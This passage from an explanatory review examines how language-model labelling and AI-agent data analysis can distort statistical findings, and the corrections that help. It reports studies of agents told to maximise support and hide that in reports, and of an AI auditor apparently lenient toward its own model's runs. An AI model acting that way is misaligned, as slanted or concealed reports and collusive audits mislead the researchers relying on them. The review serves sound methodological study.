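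The guarantee holds only on average over all cases. If the sets omit the right answer more often on hazy satellite images, coverage falls in a hazier season, just as accuracy did in the earlier example.

The method can work well when conditions stay the same. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* reports that its 90% sets contained the right answer in 94% and 90% of new cases. But Pan and colleagues note that in a continuing stream of data, dependence between successive cases can also break exchangeability.

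Changing a model's settings can break the guarantee even when the documents stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight small language models with 12 combinations of temperature and numerical precision. They aimed for 90% coverage, meaning that 90% of the answer sets would contain the right answer. On a set of difficult exam questions, coverage was 90.2% when the models ran with the same settings used to set the threshold. It averaged 63.9% when the settings differed, and 50.8% under the worst mismatch for each model. On three easier tasks, average coverage under mismatched settings was within about nine percentage points of the matched figure.

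In the message example, halving the temperature squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, so "attack" rises to 0.78 and "accident" falls to 0.16. With the old threshold, the set shrinks to "attack" alone and misses the right answer if the message describes an accident. The most probable label hasn't changed, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the problem.

Doula and Mühlhäuser mostly restored coverage by computing a threshold for each combination of settings and using the largest. This makes the prediction sets bigger and requires labelled examples from every combination that might occur. The guarantee would not cover a supplier's unannounced change to some other setting.

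Other versions handle changes in the data, but each needs additional information:

- For covariate shift, the method gives each old example a weight equal to how much more common its kind of input has become. If clear images fall from 80% to 30%, each clear example gets a weight of 0.375 and each hazy one 3.5. The user has to know these ratios, and the link between inputs and right answers must stay the same.
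- For label shift, the weights come from the old and new frequencies of each class, so the user has to know or estimate the new ones.
- For continuing drift, an adaptive version adjusts the allowed error rate after each case. With a target of 10%, it might lower the rate by 4.5 points after a miss, which makes the next set larger, and raise it by 0.5 points after a success. Over a long run this keeps misses near one in ten, but it says little about any particular week.

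The adaptive version works without a description of the shift, but it needs the right answer soon after each prediction. A flu forecaster gets official counts within weeks, but an analyst labelling incident reports may never learn the right answers unless someone keeps checking a sample by hand.

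## Errors in machine-labelled data and the findings drawn from them

Analysts who label thousands of documents usually do so to estimate a rate or compare groups. Labelling errors that look minor in individual documents can add up to a false finding.

Suppose an aid agency has 5,000 messages from each of two groups of field offices, A and B. In both groups, 30% of the messages describe a threat, and a model catches 90% of those. But group B's reporting form has a printed heading, "Security incidents", which the model sometimes mistakes for a report of one. It wrongly flags 12% of the remaining messages from group B, compared with 5% from group A. The measured rates are

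group A: 0.90 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 30.5%,

group B: 0.90 × 0.30 + 0.12 × 0.70 = 35.4%.

The gap of 4.9 points has a standard error of about 0.94 points. Researchers usually call a difference significant if its p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance, is below 0.05. Here it is about two in ten million. The agency would report that group B faces more threats, and the evidence would look overwhelming.

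The test correctly shows that the measured rates differ, but it can't distinguish a difference in threats from a difference in labelling errors. More data make this worse. With 500 messages per group, the same gap would not be significant, but with 50,000 it would be more than 16 standard errors from zero. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either, since the model labels 91% of the messages correctly.

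In general, if the true rate is r, the model catches a share c of true cases, and it wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then

measured rate = c · r + f · (1 − r).

If the true positive rate (c) and false positive rate (f) are the same in both groups, the measured difference between the groups is (c − f) times the true difference. With c at 0.90 and f at 0.05, a true difference of 10 points is measured as 8.5. Equal error rates can therefore hide a real difference, but they can't create a false one, because a true difference of zero is still measured as zero.

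Unequal error rates can do either, or reverse a finding. If group B's true rate were 23.7%, its measured rate would be 30.5%, and a real gap of six points would not appear in the measured rates. If its true rate were 27%, its measured rate would be 33.1%, and group B would seem to face more threats than group A although it actually faced fewer.

### Accurate labellers, biased estimates

Yang and Wang (2026) simulated this problem in *Benchmark Illusion* with 10,000 patient records. They used labels from three imaginary labellers to estimate how much a new antibiotic raised the risk of a bad reaction. The true effect was 1.0 in log odds, so the drug multiplied the odds of a reaction by about 2.7.

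| Simulated labeller | Accuracy (%) | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of all labels at random | 85.0 | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of reactions in patients on the drug, 1% in others | 93.6 | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of reactions in patients on the drug, 30% in others | 93.8 | 1.43 |

The least accurate labeller gave the least biased estimate. The other two had almost the same accuracy, but one made the drug look much safer than it was and the other made it look more dangerous.

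Yang and Wang chose those error rates to illustrate the point, so they also tested real models. They replaced the human labels in two published studies with labels from eight open-weight models and reran the original analyses. They kept the data, instructions and analysis code fixed and set the temperature to zero.

The first study was a trial of reading lessons with 5,494 pupils in 30 American primary schools. Human raters' scores of the pupils' essays gave an estimated effect of 0.44. Scores from all eight models also gave a positive and significant effect, but the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. A school board would get the same answer from every model about whether the lessons work, but not about whether they work well enough to pay for.

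Agreement with the human raters did not show which model's estimate of the effect to trust. Scores from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B had the highest correlation with the human scores, 0.73, but gave a rather modest effect. Scores from Gemma 3 27B had a correlation of only 0.65 but gave the largest effect, and therefore the one closest to the human result.

The second study tested whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news more often than it blames them for bad news. With labels from crowdworkers, the estimated difference in probability was about 0.24. Labels from some of the models reproduced this result, but those from Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B gave estimates with the opposite sign. Gemma and gpt-oss-120B labelled half of the news fragments differently. Occasional mistakes cannot explain that much disagreement, and Yang and Wang conclude that the models interpreted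 the task differently. A clearer definition of "attributed to officials" might have removed much of the disagreement, though the study did not test this.

### How often conclusions change

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often machine labels lead to a different conclusion from human labels. They use "LLM hacking" to mean any false conclusion that results from how a researcher configured a language model, whether or not the researcher intended it.

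Baumann and colleagues collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets, including tweets, news articles, party manifestos and survey answers. Eighteen models labelled the texts, each with five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts. For example, they tested whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more economically right-wing sentences than Labour ones. They ran the same regression twice for every hypothesis, once with the human labels and once with a model's labels, and compared the conclusions at the 0.05 significance threshold.

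The table gives the percentage of cases in which the machine labels showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none (a false positive), missed one that the human labels showed (a missed effect), or showed a significant difference in the opposite direction. The last column gives the average error in effect size when the model got the effect's existence and direction right.

| Labels from | Combined risk | False positives | Missed effects | Reversed effects | Error in size |
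|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.2 | 26.3 | 31.7 | 4.3 | 40.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31.6 | 25.7 | 32.4 | 5.0 | 41.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 29.3 | 37.0 | 6.9 | 48.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50.3 | 25.8 | 59.1 | 15.7 | 77.1 |
| Random choice | 52.6 | 8.0 | 93.0 | 4.3 | – |

The study's headline figures are that about 31% of hypotheses lead to wrong conclusions with the best models, and about half with the smallest. These figures are the combined risk, which adds the three error rates and divides by two. This gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference, so the combined risk is not a plain count of hypotheses. The columns for missed and reversed effects are more useful to a researcher who mostly tests real effects.

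The randomly chosen labels in the last row produced few false positives because their errors were unrelated to the groups. GPT-4o's labels were far more accurate but produced three times as many false positives, so most of those must come from something that varies between the groups, as the printed heading did in the convoy agency's case.

The risk of a wrong conclusion varied between tasks, from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for some models on political ideology or factual accuracy. High accuracy usually meant lower risk but did not guarantee it. In one task based on children's essays, some configurations scored 93% on F1 (a measure that combines the share of true cases found with the share of flags that are right) and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Estimates of effect size were poor in every task. When an effect was correctly found using GPT-4o's labels, the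 estimated size was within 10% of the estimate from human labels only 2.7% of the time.

Researchers had mostly not looked for such errors. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers, of which 85 recommended language models for labelling, at least under some conditions. Of those 85 papers, 48 disregarded validation of the model.

### Choosing the configuration that gives the desired result

A dishonest researcher can produce false findings much more often than chance would by choosing which model and prompt to use. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. For 98.1% of the real effects, at least one combination hid the effect, and for 68.3%, at least one reversed it. Even when the choice was limited to the seven best models, a false positive was possible for 69.7% of the hypotheses where the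 human labels showed no significant difference.

These figures depend on how many combinations the researcher can try. Eighteen models with five prompts each give 90 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁹⁰, or 99%. Real attempts are far from independent, because they all label the same texts, but the calculation shows why a figure near 100% is unsurprising and why honest reporting has to include the attempts that failed. Trying many combinations is also cheap, as Baumann and colleagues spent about $520 on all their labels and confidence ratings from GPT-4o and its smaller version.

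The traditional defence against this is preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before collecting data. It works poorly here because researchers can privately test a released language model as often as they like, then preregister the configuration that worked. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers commit to running the final analysis on the first suitable model released after the preregistration, since they cannot tune a prompt to a model that does not exist yet.

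The study tested the idea on 20 models from four companies, using two tasks with known answers. One was to estimate how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by a machine, presumably none. The other was to judge from food diaries whether people ate less on the second of two days, although nothing had happened in between. When one of 11 configurations produced a false effect with one model, the effect disappeared with the next model in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries. In a preregistered trial with a model released later, six of seven false effects disappeared.

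The diary result is weaker than it looks, because many of the false effects that disappeared may have been due to chance rather than a bias peculiar to one model. A configuration counted as successful if it chose the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs, which a labeller choosing at random between the two days would do about 31% of the time. Such a labeller would fail to repeat its success 69% of the time, which is close to the observed figure. Thomas and colleagues also report results for other thresholds, and removing chance results is useful in itself. But about a quarter of the false effects carried over, so the method only partly solves the problem.

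### The threshold, the task and the prompt

Baumann and colleagues also used a regression over 1.4 million combinations of hypothesis, model and prompt to find what predicts a wrong conclusion. The table shows each factor's share of the variance that the regression explained.

| Factor | Share of explained variance (%) |
|---|---|
| Whether there was a significant difference | 56.6 |
| Task | 20.8 |
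| Distance from the significance threshold | 10.2 |
| Labelling performance (F1) | 7.7 |
| Model | 2.5 |
| Solved examples in the prompt | 0.1 |
| Detailed or brief instructions | 0.01 |

The table supports the summary's claim that closeness to the threshold is the strongest predictor only if the first and third rows are combined. Together, those rows account for two-thirds of the explained variance.

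Errors were more common when results were close to the significance threshold. Where the human labels gave a p-value just above 0.05, the machine labels produced a false positive almost 70% of the time. Changing a single label can be enough to make such a result significant, whether people or machines do the labelling. If 300 of 1,000 texts in one group have a label and 340 of 1,000 in the other, the p-value is 0.055. With 341 in the second group, it drops just below 0.05. But even highly significant results from machine labels were sometimes false.

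The tiny share for prompts is mostly consistent with the sensitivity to wording described earlier. The regression included only two features of a prompt, whether it contained solved examples and whether its instructions were detailed, and left out the exact wording. Any effect that a prompt had on accuracy would also show up in the row for labelling performance, and the best and worst prompts for a model differed by more than 10 points on that measure, on average. The whole regression explained only 15.4% of the variance. The finding supports only the narrower claim that adding examples or detail to a prompt does little to protect a conclusion once accuracy is taken into account.

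### How much of the 31% is real

Dallas Card, in the blog post *Language Model Hacking*, calls the results convincing overall but doubts parts of the design. He mainly objects that the study treats human labels as the truth. The quality of such labels varies widely in this field, and a leading model may sometimes be more reliable than the crowdworkers or students who did the original labelling. In those cases, some of the "missed effects" could be false findings in the human data.

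Card also questions the hypotheses. A program generated slightly more than half of them by splitting the texts by length, keywords or chance, rather than by using information in the original datasets. Few researchers would care whether texts containing a certain word differ from the rest. The word itself can also influence the model's label, which makes these groups a harsh test, though real groups of texts also differ in vocabulary. Card would have liked more emphasis on the random splits, where no real difference can exist and every significant result beyond the expected 5% points to a fault.

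Baumann and colleagues first tested whether the effect from machine labels differed significantly from the effect from human labels. It did in 58–66% of the conclusions that counted as wrong, depending on the model. In the rest, the two estimates were statistically indistinguishable but fell on opposite sides of the significance threshold. The researchers then allowed for the possibility that the human result was itself a fluke. The combined risk hardly changed, but GPT-4o's false positive rate rose by more than 11 percentage points while missed effects became rarer.

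The 31% figure is a fair estimate of how often a researcher would write a different conclusion, but it overstates how often the machine labels gave a clearly different measurement. Card's criticism also does little to weaken the finding about deliberate manipulation. If a researcher can get opposite results from the same texts by changing the model, at least one result is wrong, regardless of the human labels.

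### Newer models

The models in the study are now old. Its version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024, and its newest open-weight models came out in 2025. Among the Llama models, going from 1 to 8 billion parameters lowered the combined risk by about 14 points, but going from 8 to 70 billion lowered it by only 5.

Better models appear to fix only some labelling errors. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) separates errors specific to a model from errors that stem from the task, such as unclear boundaries between categories. On four tasks, GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-3.5, mainly because it made fewer model-specific errors. The share of errors due to the task stayed much the same under every prompting method tried. If an agency has not decided whether a scuffle at a checkpoint counts as an attack, a better model will not make its labels for such events stable.

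*Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) reran a published text analysis under many reasonable combinations of analytic choices. Switching between language models changed the estimates, and some models ignored the required answer format. A support vector machine, a much older kind of classifier trained on labelled examples, was comparatively robust and would probably have been enough to reach the original conclusions.

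None of these studies repeats the design of Baumann and colleagues with the leading models of 2026, so there is no figure for current models comparable to the 31%. The preregistered test by Thomas and colleagues shows that the problem remained in spring 2026, since seven configurations still produced false effects on the new model's predecessor.

### Correcting the estimate with human labels

An analyst can get an unbiased rate from an imperfect labeller by correcting for its average error, which a modest sample of human labels can estimate. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea into a general method that requires no assumptions about the model.

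Let Y be the human label for a document and M the machine label, each 1 for a threat and 0 otherwise. For any set of documents,

average of Y = average of M + average of (Y − M),

because the two averages of M cancel. The analyst can compute the first term on the right from all N documents, which is cheap. The second needs human labels, so the analyst estimates it from a random sample of n:

corrected rate = (1/N) Σ Mᵢ + (1/n) Σ (Yⱼ − Mⱼ).

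The first sum runs over all documents and the second over the sample. The result is right on average no matter how biased the model is, because the second term measures that bias and removes it.

In group B, the average machine label is 0.354. The difference Y − M is +1 for a missed threat, which happens in 0.30 × 0.10 = 3% of messages, and −1 for a false flag, which happens in 0.70 × 0.12 = 8.4%. The average difference is therefore 0.030 − 0.084 = −0.054. Adding it to the average machine label gives a corrected rate of 0.354 − 0.054 = 0.300, or 30%, which is the true rate.

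Any one sample will miss that figure by some amount. The variance of Y − M is 0.114 − 0.054², or about 0.111. With 200 human labels, the standard error of the correction is

√(0.111 / 200) ≈ 2.4 points.

The 5,000 machine labels add very little to that standard error. If the agency used only the 200 human labels, the standard error would be √(0.21 / 200), or 3.2 points. The machine labels are worth having because, combined with the 200 human labels, they give about the same precision as 370 human labels.

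The correction beats human labels alone only if Y − M varies less than Y does. With a true rate of 30%, the variance of Y is 0.21, so the correction makes the estimate worse if the model mislabels more than about 21% of documents. For a rare category with a true rate of 5%, that limit falls to about 5%.

A later version of the method avoids this trap by giving the machine labels a weight λ. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the formula:

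corrected rate = (λ/N) Σ Mᵢ + (1/n) Σ (Yⱼ − λ · Mⱼ).

The first sum covers only documents without a human label. Setting λ to 1 gives the simple correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the model's labels. Any fixed λ leaves the estimate unbiased, and a good choice guarantees a variance no larger than with human labels alone. In group B, the best value is about 0.7, which lowers the standard error to about 2.2 points.

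### Design-based supervised learning

Most research questions need a regression rather than a single rate. Naoki Egami and colleagues developed design-based supervised learning for this purpose in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023). In its simplest form, the method gives every document a corrected label,

Ỹᵢ = Mᵢ + (Rᵢ / πᵢ) · (Yᵢ − Mᵢ),

where Rᵢ is 1 if a person labelled the document and 0 if not, and πᵢ is the probability with which the researcher chose it for human labelling. The researcher then runs the regression on the corrected labels.

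With 200 messages chosen from 5,000, each πᵢ is 0.04. A message outside the sample keeps its machine label. A message in the sample that the model wrongly flagged gets 1 + 25 × (0 − 1) = −24. This value also accounts for the 24 similar errors that nobody checked, so it makes no sense as a label for one message. The average over all 5,000 is the same as with the simple correction above.

The researcher can sample some kinds of document more often than others, as long as each document's probability of selection, πᵢ, is known and above zero. But very small probabilities make the estimate unstable, because an error in a document with a πᵢ of 0.005 counts 200 times if that document is sampled.

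In early tests, Egami and colleagues found low bias on 18 labelling tasks, and their confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (2023) reports that even with 25 human labels, the intervals contained the true value more than 86% of the time on every task, including those where the model labelled badly. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) found that both corrections could beat human labels alone, but that design-based supervised learning did worse on a misinformation dataset at every sample size. The researchers suspect the instability that comes with weighting, but could not confirm the cause.

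### False positives against missed effects

The standard error of a corrected estimate reflects its actual uncertainty, which can be large. Suppose the agency has 200 human labels for each group. The corrected difference between A and B is zero on average, as it should be, but its standard error is about 3 points instead of 0.94. The agency would miss a real difference of five points more than 60% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the agency would need about 650 human labels per group, or about 1,300 per group without the model. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with free software for planning such sample sizes.

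Baumann and colleagues found the same trade-off on a large scale. They compared 21 ways of using between 25 and 1,000 human labels. When they replaced machine labels with human ones where available, the false positive rate stayed at 30–38%. Design-based supervised learning lowered the rate substantially. Confidence-driven inference, a related method in which people label the documents the model has probably got wrong, lowered it to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But the corrections also raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with plain substitution.

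That comparison is a little unfair to the corrections, because plain substitution misses fewer effects partly by producing so many positive findings, real or not. Human labels alone are a better comparison, and on average the corrections did no better than those. With 100 human labels and no model, the false positive rate was about 10%. With 1,000, the combined risk was about 20%, lower than with any method that used machine labels. Strong models did reduce the risk when researchers had very few human labels.

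Card finds this the most surprising result, because in theory a good correction should do at least as well as the human labels it uses. He suspects that a few bad cases may distort the average. Another possible reason is that the theoretical guarantees apply to large samples, while the software has to estimate several extra quantities from the same 25 or 100 labels. According to Card, a parallel study by Eddie Yang and colleagues found that design-based supervised learning became worthwhile at around 800 to 1,000 human labels for most studies. For an analyst with a hundred labels and one question, it is probably simplest to analyse those labels without the model.

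### Where the human sample has to come from

The correction removes only the errors that occur in the sample, so the sample must come from the conditions in which the model is used. Suppose the agency has checked 200 messages, all from group A. The model misses 3% of them and wrongly flags 3.5%, so the correction is −0.5 points. Applied to group B, this correction gives 34.9%, when the correct figure is 30%. The error is almost as large as before, but the result may look more reliable because it now has a confidence interval and comes from a respected method.

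Pooling the groups to estimate the error does not correct a comparison between them. A sample drawn equally from both would give an average correction of about −3 points, which would lower both rates equally and leave the false gap of 4.9 points unchanged. The agency has to estimate the error separately for each group, or use a regression method that ties each correction to the document it came from.

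A human-labelled sample also applies only to the period and model version it covers. If a field office redesigns its form in June, a sample from May does not measure the model's errors in July. If the supplier updates the model halfway through the project, messages labelled before and after the update need separate samples, unless the agency relabels all of them with one version. Egami and colleagues limit their method to a collection of documents that is complete from the outset, and they say it does not cover a shift in the target population. An agency with a steady stream of messages can get around this by drawing a new random sample every month, but it has to keep paying people to read the messages.

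Any faults in the human labels also carry over into the corrections. If the same printed heading misleads the people who check group B's messages, Y and M share the error, and the difference between them cannot reveal it. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) addresses imperfect human labels. For cases where no trustworthy labels exist, Hansen (2026), in *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, proposes checking whether a language model can reconstruct a passage from its labels without changing the meaning. A good reconstruction would suggest that the labels capture something in the text, but it would not show that errors are equally common in the groups an analyst wants to compare.

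Finally, both methods correct totals and relationships but not individual documents. After the correction, the agency knows that about 30% of group B's messages describe a threat, but not which flagged messages are false alarms or which unflagged ones describe an attack.

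## Analyses carried out entirely by AI agents

Besides labelling the convoy agency's incident records, an AI agent that can run code can clean them, choose a statistical method, apply it and write the conclusion. Any labelling errors carry over into the analysis, and each later step involves further choices.

Suppose the agency asks an agent whether attacks rose after a ceasefire ended. The agent has to decide whether to date an attack by when it happened or when someone reported it, whether two reports of an ambush are duplicates, what to do about an office that sent nothing in March, and whether to count attacks per month or per convoy. Ten such decisions with two reasonable options each allow 1,024 different analyses, and an expert might accept most of them.

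A small bias in each decision can change the conclusion. Suppose an agent makes ten decisions, each of which moves the estimated trend up or down by the same amount, and reports a rise if at least six move it up. If it picks the upward option half the time, it reports a rise in 38% of runs. If a phrase in the instructions raises that share to 60%, only one decision in ten changes on average, but the agent reports a rise in 63% of runs. The effect can be larger if the agent sees its results along the way, because it can try several analyses and report one.

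### Ten runs of the same request

Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, measured how much results vary when a model repeats an analysis under identical conditions. They gave six models 12 yearly files of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. The models had to combine the files, find people reappointed to the same position, calculate each department's yearly reappointment rate, and test whether that rate was related to the number of appointments. Each model ran ten times with each combination of two prompting methods and four temperatures, for a total of 480 attempts.

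Runs with identical settings often gave different results, even at temperature zero, where rounding differences can still change the generated text. The regression caused little trouble, and the models' results differed from a human analyst's mostly because of how the models prepared the data. Some of the code skipped files or kept records with no department name. When two records tied for the earliest date, the sorting method determined which one counted as the first appointment. These choices produced distinct clusters of estimates that differed in size and even in sign.

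The conclusions varied less than the estimates. Most runs, like the human analysis, found no significant relationship. Only a few could have led to a different conclusion, and all of those came from prompts that requested the whole analysis at once.

The models in this study wrote code without seeing it run. Gemini Flash 3 completed every attempt when it wrote a single script but none when it wrote five separate scripts, because the second script always failed on a wrong file path. An agent that could read the error message would probably fix the path, but an odd way of breaking ties produces no error message.

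### Instructions to find support

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, changed the instructions as well. Their agents tested one hypothesis on each of three datasets: that football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players, that AI assistance makes programmers slower, and that people who watch more television news have policy views closer to their stated ideology. The researchers fixed the quantity to estimate, used four models, and gave each agent one of five personas:

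- The standard persona was neutral.
- The negative persona suspected that the hypothesis was false.
- The positive persona was convinced that it was true and needed the result for a journal article.
- The confirmation-seeking persona had orders to find the strongest defensible support.
- The strongly confirmation-seeking persona also had orders, in capital letters, to maximise the evidence, and to keep quiet about this in the report.

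An AI auditor read the full record of all 4,946 runs and passed 67% of them. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed between the negative persona and the strongly confirmation-seeking one by 34 percentage points for television news and 66 for programming. Counting only the runs that passed the audit reduced the difference but did not eliminate it.

Most of that gap reflects a change in the task rather than brittleness. The confirmation-seeking prompts told agents to search exhaustively through types of model, use one-sided tests and lead with the most favourable defensible result, so an agent that followed them gave a different answer because the user had asked for one. The difference between the negative and positive personas is a fairer test of brittleness, since a user's opinion should not change what the data show. That difference was modest by comparison.

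The auditor rejected 21–23% of runs with the first three personas and 53% and 57% with the other two. It caught much of the manipulation but still passed nearly half of the runs with those two personas. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the four analysts, and it rejected fewer of that model's runs (18%) than of any other's (26–48%). That model may have done better work, but the auditor may also have been more lenient toward it.

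### Stated beliefs and room to search

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, got opposing findings from AI agents without asking for them. Each agent received a short paragraph stating a belief, for example that immigration weakens support for the welfare state, and then an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. The agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, with access to all its earlier results, and chose one of the hundred models to report.

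On the immigration question, agents with opposite beliefs tended to report effects with opposite signs, and their average estimates were 0.020 apart. Among 42 human teams that had stated their views on immigration and studied the same survey data, the gap was 0.028. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures between countries and years, leaving no real relationship, a gap of 0.008 remained between the agents. Three other questions, on coffee, social media and gut bacteria, also produced gaps.

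The divergence took time to develop, which may explain why Bertran and colleagues saw so little effect from framing. In the first round, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results on all four questions. The gap grew over the next nine rounds and widened again when each agent picked its final analysis. Bertran and colleagues did not require their agents to fit a hundred models, so beliefs had fewer chances to affect the results. This explanation is untested, and the two studies also differ in their models and questions.

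Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, likewise found little effect from small changes. They ran an OpenAI agent 100 times on each of 11 datasets, 20 times with each of five changes that should not matter. Two changes added a strong statement that the answer was yes or no, and the others added irrelevant columns or altered the column names. The type of change accounted for less than 6% of the variance in the agent's answers on every dataset, and chance alone would give about 4% with groups of that size. Most of the variation was between runs with the same type of change, which suggests nondeterminism more than brittleness.

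### Where the paths divide

Agents' work can be logged in full, so researchers can trace opposing conclusions back to the decisions behind them. Miao and colleagues kept 4,392 analyses of the immigration question that had passed an AI review. The choice of immigration measure mattered most. With other choices equal, analyses that used the number of immigrants living in a country had about a ninth of the odds of a positive result, while those that used the number arriving had about five times the odds. Agents with pro-immigration beliefs used arrivals more often.

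The logs also show how agents with different beliefs interpreted similar results. Two of them got almost the same small negative estimates from a simple regression. The anti-immigration agent treated these as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent attributed them to differences between countries and added terms to control for those differences. Either response is defensible. Across all the analyses, such terms made a positive result slightly less likely, so the agent's reasoning did not always favor its belief.

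Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, mapped the decisions in 204 of Bertran and colleagues' red-card analyses, together with scripts from 19 human teams. They found 317 forks, meaning questions that different analyses answered in mutually exclusive ways. Most of these were rare. To find the ones that mattered, they computed an effective number of options,

1 / Σ sᵢ²,

where sᵢ is the share of analyses that took option i. A 90–10 split gives 1.2 and a 70–30 split gives 1.7. Only 17 forks had a value above 1.5 and appeared in at least a quarter of the analyses.

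The analytic choice most closely linked to the verdict was how to calculate the standard error. The same players and referees appear many times in the red-card data, and an analysis that treats every record as independent can make the standard error too small. If the estimated effect is 0.30, a standard error of 0.12 puts it 2.5 standard errors from zero, which is significant. A standard error of 0.18 puts the same estimate only 1.7 standard errors from zero, which is not. This fits the finding that analytic choices predicted the verdict moderately well but hardly predicted the size of the effect. These are correlations, since nobody assigned the choices at random.

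An analyst who reads only the agent's report will miss some of the agent's decisions. Balaji and colleagues estimate that 7–9% of decisions appeared in the code but not in the text. That figure is uncertain, because it roughly doubled in one comparison when they used a different model to match code to text.

### Human teams also disagree

The main reply to these findings is that human analysts also reach conflicting conclusions from the same data. The red-card question comes from a 2018 study by Silberzahn and colleagues, in which 20 of 29 teams found significant evidence of bias. The teams' estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players to almost three times the odds. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five people reanalysed each of 100 claims, one per published study, and only 34% of the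 reanalyses gave the same result within a set tolerance. According to *Same Data, Different Results*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, most reanalyses still supported the original claim, and experienced analysts also disagreed with one another.

Rewolinski and colleagues compared people and agents on the red-card data. Their agent scored its own answer from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes), and three data scientists scored the 29 human reports on the same scale. Scores were above 50 for 76% of the human analyses and 86% of the agent's. With only 29 human reports, this difference could easily be due to chance.

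The agent's scores clustered tightly around 70 (a moderate yes) and 40 (a weak no), while the human scores were spread more evenly. One plausible reason is that a single model uses a few standard approaches, and one or two decisions determine which it follows. But each human score was an average over three raters, which smooths out clusters, and 29 teams have more varied training than one model.

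The reply is right that much of the disagreement comes from questions that leave the method open, and that a better model would not remove it. It is less reassuring about the use of agents. Human teams are too slow and expensive for anyone to commission a hundred and publish the most convenient result, but an agent in Miao and colleagues' study took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. The agents also differed far more than the human teams in how statistically significant their results looked, with a gap between the two camps of 5.7 standard errors for agents and 0.6 for people.

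Reviewing the finished report offers limited protection. In the same study, an AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the reports, and a majority of a three-person panel agreed with it on 31 of 40 sampled reports. But the panel members often disagreed with each other, so a pass is weak evidence of quality. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) studied a related task, judging whether published social science can be reproduced, and give their result in the title, *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*.

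### Whether to average the answers

If agents' errors were independent, an analyst could run many agents and average their estimates. But runs of one model share its habits. Let b be the error that all its runs have in common and s the standard deviation between runs. The typical error of an average over n runs is then

√(b² + s²/n).

If b is 3 points and s is 6, a single run is typically off by 6.7 points and the average of 100 runs by 3.1. More runs will never bring the average's typical error below 3. Someone who treated the 100 runs as independent would report a standard error of 0.6, about a fifth of the typical error of 3.1.

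Nobody knows how large b usually is, but some evidence suggests it isn't small. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) used AI agents to repeat a many-analyst study of financial markets originally done by humans. The agents disagreed, mostly over choices that human researchers also make. AI peer review did not remove the disagreement, and where the agents converged, they seemed to be imitating example papers instead of responding to criticism. That kind of agreement reduces s without changing b.

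Cui and Alexander recommend using models from at least two providers, which helps if the models make different mistakes. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt their collection of analyses with an OpenAI agent in place of Anthropic's, the ranking of human results from least to most extreme hardly changed (correlation 0.93). This suggests that the method is stable, but also that the two agents tend to analyze data in much the same way.

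An average can also be meaningless. The number of immigrants in a country and the number arriving are different measures, so the mean of their effects doesn't estimate the effect of either. For the red-card data, the agent's average score was 64, which falls between its two usual answers.

### Reporting every result

The alternative is to report the whole distribution of estimates. A specification curve plots them from lowest to highest, with their confidence intervals, and shows below each estimate the choices that produced it. A reader can then see how many analyses support the claim and which choices that support depends on.

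For the immigration question, 71% of Miao and colleagues' 4,392 analyses gave a negative estimate. The middle 95% of estimates ranged from 5.3 standard errors below zero to 2.9 above, so the same data could yield a statistically significant finding in either direction. In the effect's own units, that range was 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis. Reporting one analysis with its usual confidence interval would therefore have left out most of the uncertainty.

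They also propose a number, the m-value, for how unusual a reported result is. If T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the collection and t₀ is the reported one,

m = 2 · min{ P(T ≤ t₀), P(T ≥ t₀) }.

An m-value measures how surprising a result would be if the analysis varied and the data stayed fixed, the reverse of a p-value. If 1% of the analyses gave a result at least as high as the reported one, m is 0.02. Of the results that human teams had reported on immigration, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected from random draws. Among the statistically significant results, the share was 40%.

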